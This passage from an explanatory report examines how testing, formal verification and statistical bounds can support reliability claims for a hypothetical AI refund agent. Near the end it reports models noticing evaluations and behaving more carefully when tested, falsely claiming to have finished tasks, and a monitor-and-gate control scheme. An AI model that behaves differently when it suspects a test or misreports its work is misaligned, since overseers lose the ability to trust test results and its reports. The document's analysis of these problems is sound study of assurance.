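A reviewer can point to the line in the conventional refund program that compares the order's age with 30. A large language model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Nobody can identify which of them encode the 30-day rule or show that no special case exists for day 17. A correct answer for an order 12 days old is therefore weak evidence about one 17 days old, and even about the same order described in different words. Joshi and colleagues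 found that rewording prompts caused failures.

Developers might instead argue from the training process, since they know how they produced the model. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a system that should not discriminate by race. Removing race from the training data does not ensure that race can't affect the decisions, because the model may use a substitute, such as a postcode. Assigning race at random during training may work better, although the argument is still weak compared with a review of code. Most companies that build on a general-purpose language model also did not choose its training data.

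A more promising objection is that nobody needs to understand a network in order to prove things about it. A computer can analyse the numbers directly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem as follows. A network computes a function f. Given a set X of inputs and a required property ψ of the outputs, the task is to show that

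for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

The verification program looks for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in X, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

As Levy and Perl recount, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that this could work for a safety-critical system by applying their method to networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. The networks have only 300 neurons each and take five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. A typical property is that the network never indicates that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The third premise, that this kind of inference from design is unavailable, is therefore false for small networks with well-defined inputs.

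The work of verification can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. The neurons in these networks are of a common type called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With a fixed set of neurons passing their numbers on, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic. But 300 neurons can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method that always gives an answer can take exponentially long in the worst case.

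Practical tools avoid most of the combinations by calculating limits on what each layer can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. A simple tool that works one layer at a time calculates only that y₁ and y₂ are each at most 2, so its limit for z is 4. It therefore can't prove that z never exceeds 3 and returns "unknown", even though the property is true.

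The tool can then divide the inputs into smaller regions and try again. In the quarter where x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ at most 1, so z is at most 3. The other three quarters also give limits of 3 or less, which proves the property. Four regions were enough for two inputs, but the number can become unmanageable with thousands of inputs and neurons. The best tools therefore also track how the layers depend on each other, which would have given the exact limit of 2 immediately in this example.

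Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. The problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety across the whole range of states |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice across ranges of flight conditions |
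| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The same label when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same label when between one pixel and all of them may change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. Many of these problems involve networks with millions of parameters, so Levy and Perl's statement that formal methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is too sweeping.

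The score is high partly because the problems have to be chosen to fit a total time limit of six hours for each set. The researchers who contributed the vision transformers, for example, cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

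For large networks, verification tools usually prove local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same when a particular input changes slightly. One set of problems uses image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to be easy to verify. The best of them labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% the label was both correct and provably stable when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs cover infinitely many untested images, but only ones almost identical to an image somebody has already tested, so none of them covers a photograph of a different dog.

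Faster tools would help with larger networks. Memory is one bottleneck, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced memory use by splitting the calculation across two graphics processors. One of their methods halved the memory needed but gave limits several hundred units too loose on a six-layer network. Another gave the same limits as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. These savings are useful, but they do not change the exponential worst case.

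Even unlimited computing power would not produce a specification for the refund agent. A verifier needs a mathematical definition of the set X. For ACAS Xu, X is a range of distances, angles and speeds. For the agent, X might be every message from a customer whose claim is unfair, and nobody knows how to define that as a set of token sequences. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input, so it is far simpler than a model that reads arbitrary complaints. The second premise therefore applies even if the third eventually fails.

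Verifiers are also part of the trusted base, and they make mistakes. In the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round numbers, so a network may behave differently in practice on an input very close to the boundary of a property. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make unreliable verifiers safe to use, as it does for unreliable theorem provers.

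### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to design AI systems so that guarantees are possible. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed one such approach, Guaranteed Safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the AI's environment and a specification of which effects on it are acceptable. A verifier would have to prove that the AI's actions meet the specification within that model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

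*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes one line of research that would extract some of what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary, formally verified code. It compares this to a physicist who can write a program for a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not for how they recognise their own mother. People most often need learned models for the second kind of knowledge, so this method would leave much of the problem unsolved.

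ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, a major attempt to put these ideas into practice, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had abandoned its search for a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

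The revised plan, which Ammann wrote as the new director in May 2026, moves £18 million into tools for building and checking mathematical models and proofs. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme will concentrate first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA changed direction in response to faster progress in AI, not because verification had failed, so the change is not evidence that Guaranteed Safe AI can't work. But most of what ARIA now wants AI to produce under the programme, such as software and hardware designs with proofs attached, falls under the exception for checkable outputs. Proofs of this kind would not guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose model.

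The programme still aims to verify some learned systems, including networks that control power grids. For these it relies on certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system is safe. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If engineers can show that it always falls, they know the system will settle down. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a small trusted program can check it.

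Such a guarantee holds in the mathematical model of the grid, and engineers have good equations for power grids. A similar guarantee for the refund agent would need a mathematical model of the shop's customers, including the dishonest ones, and a formal definition of an undeserved refund. Bloomfield and Rushby call the existing proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative, which seems fair for systems that deal mainly with people.

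### How different conventional software really is

People who argue for new methods of testing AI often exaggerate how certain we can be about conventional software. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, attributes the difference between the two to the randomness of AI outputs. It states that in a deterministic system, passing a set of tests is "a proof of correctness under the tested conditions". That is true only if the tested conditions are the exact inputs the testers tried. Dijkstra's multiplier was deterministic, yet it could have passed a million tests and failed on the next pair of numbers.

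Developers rarely prove large conventional programs correct. Tu and colleagues report that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 22 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, took six person-years and ran to 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the program. Without such effort, a large program is unlikely to be free of errors. Dijkstra points out that if a program has N parts, each with an independent probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ. If it has 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is about 37%.

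Bertolino and Strigini accept that most well-known software, from telephone exchanges to word processors, has a negligible chance of being free of defects. They consider strong claims of perfection plausible mainly when developers have thoroughly checked a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or when the claim covers only one kind of failure and is backed by a proof or rigorous checks. Despite careful development, the guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and they note that a single realistic test would have exposed it.

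For much ordinary business software, then, P_perf is about zero, just as it is for the refund agent, and passing every test proves less than developers may think. But if one component of a conventional system is critical, engineers can keep it small, specify it exactly, review every line and, if necessary, prove it correct. They can do the same for the ordinary software around an AI model, but they currently have no comparable option for the large model itself. Sifakis (2026) similarly argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that trust in traditional systems rests on evidence from established engineering methods. He concludes that AI components alone can't yet guarantee the failure rates that safety-critical systems need, around one failure in 100 million hours.

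Only one inference therefore fails to carry over, the one from cases a system has passed to particular untested cases. Tests of a learned model still uncover failures, and randomly drawn tests still support an estimate of how often it fails, as long as conditions stay the same and no attacker chooses the requests.

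## What acceptance testing can bound: the failure rate under tested conditions

Suppose the shop's owner draws 3,000 requests at random from the operational profile, runs the refund agent on each, and has a grader check the results. The grader finds no failures. The agent's failure probability could still be above zero, but the higher it is, the less likely the agent is to handle all 3,000 requests without a failure, so the owner can put an upper limit on that probability.

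### Tests without a failure

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on one request. If the tests are independent of each other, then

P(no failure in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 3,000 tests, this chance is about 74% if p is 0.0001, 5% if p is 0.001, and less than one in a trillion if p is 0.01. The owner can therefore dismiss 0.01 but not 0.0001. To draw a line between them, the owner picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and rules out every p that would make a clean run less likely than α. The largest p that remains is the bound:

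(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to −ln(α)/n, which is about 3/n for α = 5% and 4.6/n for α = 1%. At α = 5%, 3,000 clean tests therefore bound the agent's failure probability at about 0.001. At 1,000 requests a day, that still allows an average of one failure a day.

The bound applies only to the tested mix of requests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) stresses that this mix has to match the one in real use.

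The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. In their testing guidelines, Littlewood and Strigini correct for a grader that catches only a fraction O of failures. Each test then reveals a failure with probability O × p, so the owner has to divide the bound by O. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a bound of only 0.002.

### What "confidence" means

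The owner has 95% confidence, in the statistical sense, that the agent's failure probability p is at most 0.001. This means that an agent with a failure probability above 0.001 would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test, which is different from a 95% chance that this agent meets the bound.

The share of passing agents that meet the bound depends on which agents take the test. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents fail on one request in 1,000, and the other ten fail on one in 100,000. About 49 of the worse agents will pass by luck, along with nearly all of the ten better ones. Roughly five out of six passing agents will therefore have a failure probability just above the bound, even though the test worked as designed.

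For the same reason, a developer can't keep testing new versions until one passes. If 20 versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The developer has to allow for the number of attempts when calculating the bound.

To calculate the probability that the agent itself is good, the owner needs a prior, which states how likely each possible value of p is before the tests. When nothing is known, a common choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Littlewood and Strigini show that it gives almost the same numbers as the classical method. To be 99% sure that p is below 0.001, an assessor needs 4,602 clean tests with the uniform prior and 4,603 with the classical method. But the uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about a real product, because it implies a 50% chance that the product fails more than half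 the time.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn against treating a bound as a prediction. Being 99% sure that p is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. They prefer to ask how likely the system is to get through a certain number of future demands. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next m demands are clean after n clean tests is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the shop would have a 75% chance of no failures on the first day and a 9% chance of none in the first month.

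### Tests with some failures

If the grader finds failures, the owner can use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes it as the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. For k failures in n tests, it is the value of u that solves

P(at most k failures in n tests, if p = u) = α

where the probability on the left is the sum of C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k. With k = 0, only the term (1 − u)ⁿ remains, which gives the zero-failure bound again. For the shop's 3,000 tests, the bounds at 95% confidence are:

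| Failures found | Observed failure rate | Upper bound on p | Average failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 5.6 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to systems trained by trial and error, explains that the usual textbook margin of error is unsafe here because it relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when p is close to zero. If no test fails, the margin is zero, so three passed tests would seem to prove that a system never fails. The Clopper–Pearson bound keeps its stated confidence for any number of tests, provided they are independent and p is the same for each.

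A strict test can also reject a good agent. Suppose the shop requires a bound of 0.001 and tests an agent whose true failure probability is 0.0003. With 3,000 tests, the agent must have no failures to pass, and the chance of that is only 41%. With 10,000 tests, it can fail up to four times and still pass, which raises its chance to 82%. *Available Guardrails* recommends doing this kind of calculation at the planning stage, before collecting test data.

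After developers fix a fault found in testing, it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume that the fix made no difference than to start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite this earlier result by Littlewood and Wright in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. For example, under the uniform prior, showing a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will be free of failures takes 4,602 tests if none fail, and 9,229 if one does.

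### How failures accumulate

A small failure probability can still make a failure likely over time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the formula

P(at least one failure in n demands) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies it to the shop's 1,000 requests a day.

| True failure probability | Clean tests needed to show it (95% confidence) | Chance of a failure in a day | In 30 days | In a year |
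|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

The shop would need millions of failure-free tests to have a good chance of a year without failures. That would hardly be worthwhile for a $40 mistake, but the number of tests needed is the same however much a failure costs. A test of 3,000 requests would almost certainly catch the agent that wrongly pays $40 on one request in 100. The agent that wrongly pays $100,000 on one request in 250,000 has the same expected loss, but it would pass without a failure 98.8% of the time.

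### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini use their Poisson model, in which a system with failure rate λ gets through a time t with probability e^(−λt), to derive a limit on what a clean test can show. Suppose an observer starts with no preference among the possible values of λ and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The observer's belief about λ now has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over this belief gives

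P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another n hours without one.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a thousand copies of a system running at once would need more than a century of testing without a failure to establish even odds that the system will last the billion hours in aviation's target. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion hours would take three times as long, by the rule of 3/n.

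Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Finding and fixing enough faults to reach a very low failure rate can take impossibly long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing six faults cut a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that reaching the level required for their ten-hour mission would mean removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first,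 so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a month needs only 16 days. They set this case aside because they were concerned with real-time systems such as flight controls, but it is relevant to AI agents. The refund agent handles fewer than one request a minute, and the shop can run many copies of it in parallel on recorded requests.

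Running three million tests might be feasible, but the results also have to be graded. A person spending one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automated grader would be faster, but the measured failure rate would then depend on the grader's errors. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in conventional software. Once faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, the main doubts concerned the test equipment and the grader.

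Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Other writers have credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they say they never proposed one. Their 1993 paper suggested designing a system's surroundings so that its software does not have to be ultra-reliable. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

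### How prior confidence reduces testing

The calculations above assume that the observer knows only the system's test results. Evidence about its design can reduce the amount of testing needed, but assessors have to turn that evidence into a prior, and few could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

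*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples of such partial beliefs. An assessor might be 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a certain situation, or 90% confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001.

Take the first kind of belief. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults (Bertolino and Strigini's P_perf), and x its failure probability per demand if it has some. After k clean tests, the chance that the next m demands are also clean is

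[c + (1 − c)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − x)^k]

The top line is the chance of getting through the tests and the future demands, and the bottom line is the chance of getting through the tests alone. The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that makes the result lowest. A large x would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a tiny one is unlikely to cause trouble later, so the worst value lies somewhere in between. The results for a large number of tests are:

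| Prior belief | Chance of k more clean demands | Chance of 10k more clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 9% |
| 50% confident of no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% confident of no faults | at least 97% | at least 93% |
| 95% confident of no faults | at least 99% | at least 96% |

The last row shows how Bloomfield and Rushby can get ten hours of assurance from each hour of testing. But most of that 96% comes from the prior. Someone who is 95% confident before any testing that a system has no faults gives it at least a 95% chance of never failing.

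Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with an example. Suppose engineers test a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. Under one prior that would support this conclusion, the chance of lasting a million hours is already 46% before the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the engineers would have to believe in the system from the start.

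Being cautious about the prior can also increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad compare the uniform prior with a worst-case prior that agrees with it only on how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three broad ranges. For the customer who wants a 99% chance of 46 clean demands, the worst-case prior raises the number of clean tests needed from 4,602 to 46,861.

A single failure can reduce the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many tests the system has passed. This happens when the assessor's only stated belief is that the system probably has no faults. The failure proves that belief wrong, and nothing then rules out a failure probability close to 1. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is not too harsh, since it shows how little the assessor could justify before the failure. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence for further beliefs,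 such as that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed a certain level.

### What could justify a prior for a learned model

The refund agent almost certainly has faults, so its owner can't justify believing that it has none. Confidence in a limit on its failure probability would still be very useful. Suppose the owner could justify 90% confidence, before testing, that the agent fails on at most one request in 100,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a first day without failures would be at least 98%, compared with 75% under the uniform prior, and the chance of a first month without failures would be at least 69%, compared with 9%.

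The developer's track record might support such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If the observer starts with a uniform prior about how often the method works, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But the developer would first have to know that the eight earlier agents had met the target, which would take about 300,000 requests without a failure per agent at 95% confidence. The new agent would also have to be similar to the old ones in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software, and similarity between a newly trained model and the previous one is harder still to judge.

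Better evidence would be a record of the same agent handling millions of requests for other shops, checked by a reliable grader. The owner could then start with real confidence. However, that record is a very large test, and it reflects other shops' operational profiles rather than the owner's.

The owner could also make a narrower claim. Suppose a short conventional program refuses every payment above a fixed amount. Engineers can review that program line by line, so the owner might justifiably be 95% confident that the system will never make a larger payment. This prior would rest on the program's design and cover only failures that the program can block.

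### Levy and Perl's certification proposal

Levy and Perl want regulators to require a statistical bound on a high-risk AI system's failure probability before the system goes into use. They propose two stages. First, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of input variations over which the system must be reliable. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where a society accepts some accidents in return for mobility and engineers can't work out the right limit for it. Second, a statistical tool estimates an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

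The tool is called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It needs to see only a network's inputs and outputs, including the confidence that the network assigns to each possible answer. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. RoMA takes an image and makes many randomly altered copies, all within the range ε.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence given to any wrong answer.
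3. It checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer's confidence over a set threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images from one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

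Levy and Perl's case study is an automatic emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours and divide the permitted risk among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise in the sensor, weighting each share by how often the car would encounter that condition. They present this as a proof of concept. They report no measured failure rate for a real braking system and list certifying such a system as a priority for future work.

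The bell curve makes such a low target seem reachable. Counting failures alone would require billions of altered images, but RoMA can extrapolate from far fewer by fitting a curve. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average, the chance of crossing it under a normal distribution is about one in a billion. But a sample of a few thousand values will almost never include one that extreme, so the check in step 3 mostly tests the middle of the curve rather than the far end, which the safety claim depends on.

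Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the values are not normally distributed. This often happens with language models when the alterations are random typing errors. One remedy they suggest is a different kind of alteration, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, for which the values usually are normally distributed. The guarantee would then not cover the typing errors that customers make.

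The evidence offered for RoMA's accuracy comes from failure rates much higher than one in a billion. In one comparison with an exact count, RoMA estimated that a model's answers would survive 94.44% of alterations; the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate was close, but its error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times a failure probability of one in a billion.

The margin of error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's inequality conservative and note that developers can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. To get a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, they would need

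n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

unless they could show beforehand that the results vary very little from image to image. Clean tests counted directly would need about 4.6 billion, which is far fewer but still impractical. The proposal is more realistic for targets such as one failure in 100.

Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. Their method treats failures as random accidents and doesn't cover deliberate attacks. It guarantees nothing for conditions outside ε, and random sampling can miss a small group of dangerous inputs. Because gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, a pedestrian whom the network misses in the original photograph does not count against the certificate.

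Separating the two stages is still useful because an authority could set δ and then accept evidence from any sound method, including a plain Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Bounds for language models

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study a different source of chance, the model's random choice of words. They fix the prompt and ask how likely the model is to produce a harmful answer. To get an upper bound, they sample answers and apply the two-sided Clopper–Pearson formula, which splits α between an upper and a lower limit. With no harmful answers in n samples, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

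The lower limit is then zero, which can't show whether a harmful answer is possible. Nazeri and colleagues therefore compute a second lower bound without sampling. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of any path is the product of its token probabilities. The total probability of harm is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful paths a search finds. The search uses patterns in the model's internal activity to choose which branches to explore first. If those patterns are poor guides, the search finds fewer harmful paths, but the bound remains valid.

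The researchers tried this on small models with prompts that asked for dangerous or illegal information, and gave each method 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers in any of the reported runs, so the formula gave upper limits ranging from about 28% for roughly 11 sampled answers to about 4% for roughly 95. In nearly all of the same settings, the tree search proved that the probability of harm was above zero, although the proven amount was never much more than one in a million and often far smaller. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, and a sample with no harmful answers does not show that it is zero.

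The lower bound depends on the grader but not on statistical confidence. In most of the experiments, the grader was a list of forbidden words, so an answer containing any of them counted as harmful regardless of context. Unlike RoMA, the search also needs access to the model's internal workings. Both methods analyze individual inputs. Nazeri and colleagues cover one prompt at a time and plan to extend their work to populations of prompts.

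Most businesses need a bound for a population of inputs, which recent work on language models calculates with the same Clopper–Pearson method as the shop. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this method to bound the share of attacks missed by a model that screens messages. It calculates the bound from examples that were not used to write the model's instructions.

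*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much data a strict bound can require. In its experiments, a system accepts a model's answer only if the model's stated confidence is high enough, and otherwise defers. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the method certified Qwen2.5-14B on the ARC question set, and 8.1% of the model's accepted answers in a separate test were wrong. The method could not certify any model on any task at a permitted rate of 10%, including Qwen2.5-14B on ARC.

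## When the tested failure rate no longer holds

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the shop's owner has a bound of 0.001 on the refund agent's failure probability. The calculation assumes that the tested requests resemble the real ones, that the grader notices failures, that the agent stays the same, and that the tests are independent. It also treats each request as a random draw, but a dishonest customer's requests are not random. When one of these assumptions fails, the owner can sometimes calculate a weaker bound, but in other cases no bound remains.

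### A different mix of requests

Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but a customer in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, would see 90.7% accuracy.

The shop can run into the same problem without anyone touching the agent. Suppose the agent mishandles one in 10,000 routine returns and one in 50 damage claims, and that damage claims make up 1% of requests. Its failure probability is

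0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003

which is well within the bound. Then the shop switches to a careless courier, and damage claims rise to 20% of requests:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0041

The agent used to fail about twice a week. It now fails about four times a day, which is four times the rate the bound allows. This was hard to foresee from the tests, because only about 30 of the 3,000 test requests were damage claims. Thirty tests without a failure can only bound the failure probability on damage claims at 9.5%.

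The owner can still get a bound from the old tests, though a looser one, by knowing how much the mix of requests has changed. If no kind of request has become more than r times as common, and each kind is otherwise the same as before, the overall failure probability is at most r times what it was. Damage claims are 20 times as common, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.02. For a kind of request the shop never got before, such as messages in a language it has just started to support, r is infinite and the old tests give no bound.

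Testing each kind of request separately is safer. If the agent handles 3,000 routine returns and 3,000 damage claims without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.001 for each kind, and therefore for any mixture of the two. The owner's confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%, since each could be wrong 5% of the time. Wiesbrock proposes a more general version, in which testers model the system's surroundings by listing the possible situations and how often each occurs. The testers draw test cases from this model and can reweight old results when the frequencies change.

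Reweighting corrects only for listed differences, and language models can be sensitive to some that nobody would think to include. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. If the shop redesigns its contact form, the agent may receive the same complaints in a layout that the tests never covered.

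Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and advises readers to weigh those results alongside its findings on whether the model notices evaluations. An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test will fail less often in testing than in use, even if the test requests are identical to real ones.

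### Graders that miss failures

If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles. To correct for missed failures, the owner has to run a separate test to measure the share that the grader catches. Suppose the owner mixes 50 known failures into the results and the grader catches 45. The observed share is 90%, but by the Clopper–Pearson method the true share could be as low as 80%. The owner should therefore divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.00125.

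False alarms do less damage than missed failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of correct results would flag about 30 in 3,000 tests, which a person can check in an afternoon. The missed failures are among the other 2,970 results, which nobody rereads.

If the grader is itself a model, it may catch most planted failures but miss many real ones. The shop's staff would probably plant obvious mistakes, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The agent's own mistakes are more likely to involve a customer with a persuasive story, and a grader built on the same model may make the same mistake. If the grader catches 90% of the planted failures but only 10% of the agent's own, the clean tests support a bound of 0.01, eight times the owner's figure.

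The owner can make the check more realistic by planting mistakes that the agent has made before. People can also regrade a random sample of the results that the grader passed. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of these results is a missed failure, they would have to regrade 3,000 and find no failures, which is as much grading as they would have done without a model grader.

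### Updates to the agent

A test result applies to the version tested, and versions change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, then announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that the new model behaves differently from earlier ones in several ways, including how it responds to instructions written for them. One problem the guide covers is the model ending its turn before the work is done. A refund agent with that problem might approve a claim but stop before paying it.

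A new model can be better in most respects and worse in one that matters to a particular business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. However, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. A shop whose customers often claim that a manager has already approved their request might be worse off with the newer model. Editing the agent's instructions or the tool that looks up orders can also change the agent's failure rate.

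The cautious response is to run 3,000 new tests after every change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the old evidence a company can reuse. In the paper's setup, a second model, called the monitor, scores how risky each of an agent's actions is, and a gate uses the score to decide whether the action goes ahead. The company has a log of past episodes, each a complete run of one task, and wants to know how often the agent would cause harm under a new gate.

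The method replays each logged episode under the new rule, up to the first step at which the new rule would have acted differently. There are three possibilities:

- The new rule never acts differently, so the logged outcome stands.
- The new rule stops the episode. Any harm before that point still counts, and the company has to declare in advance how it values the unfinished task.
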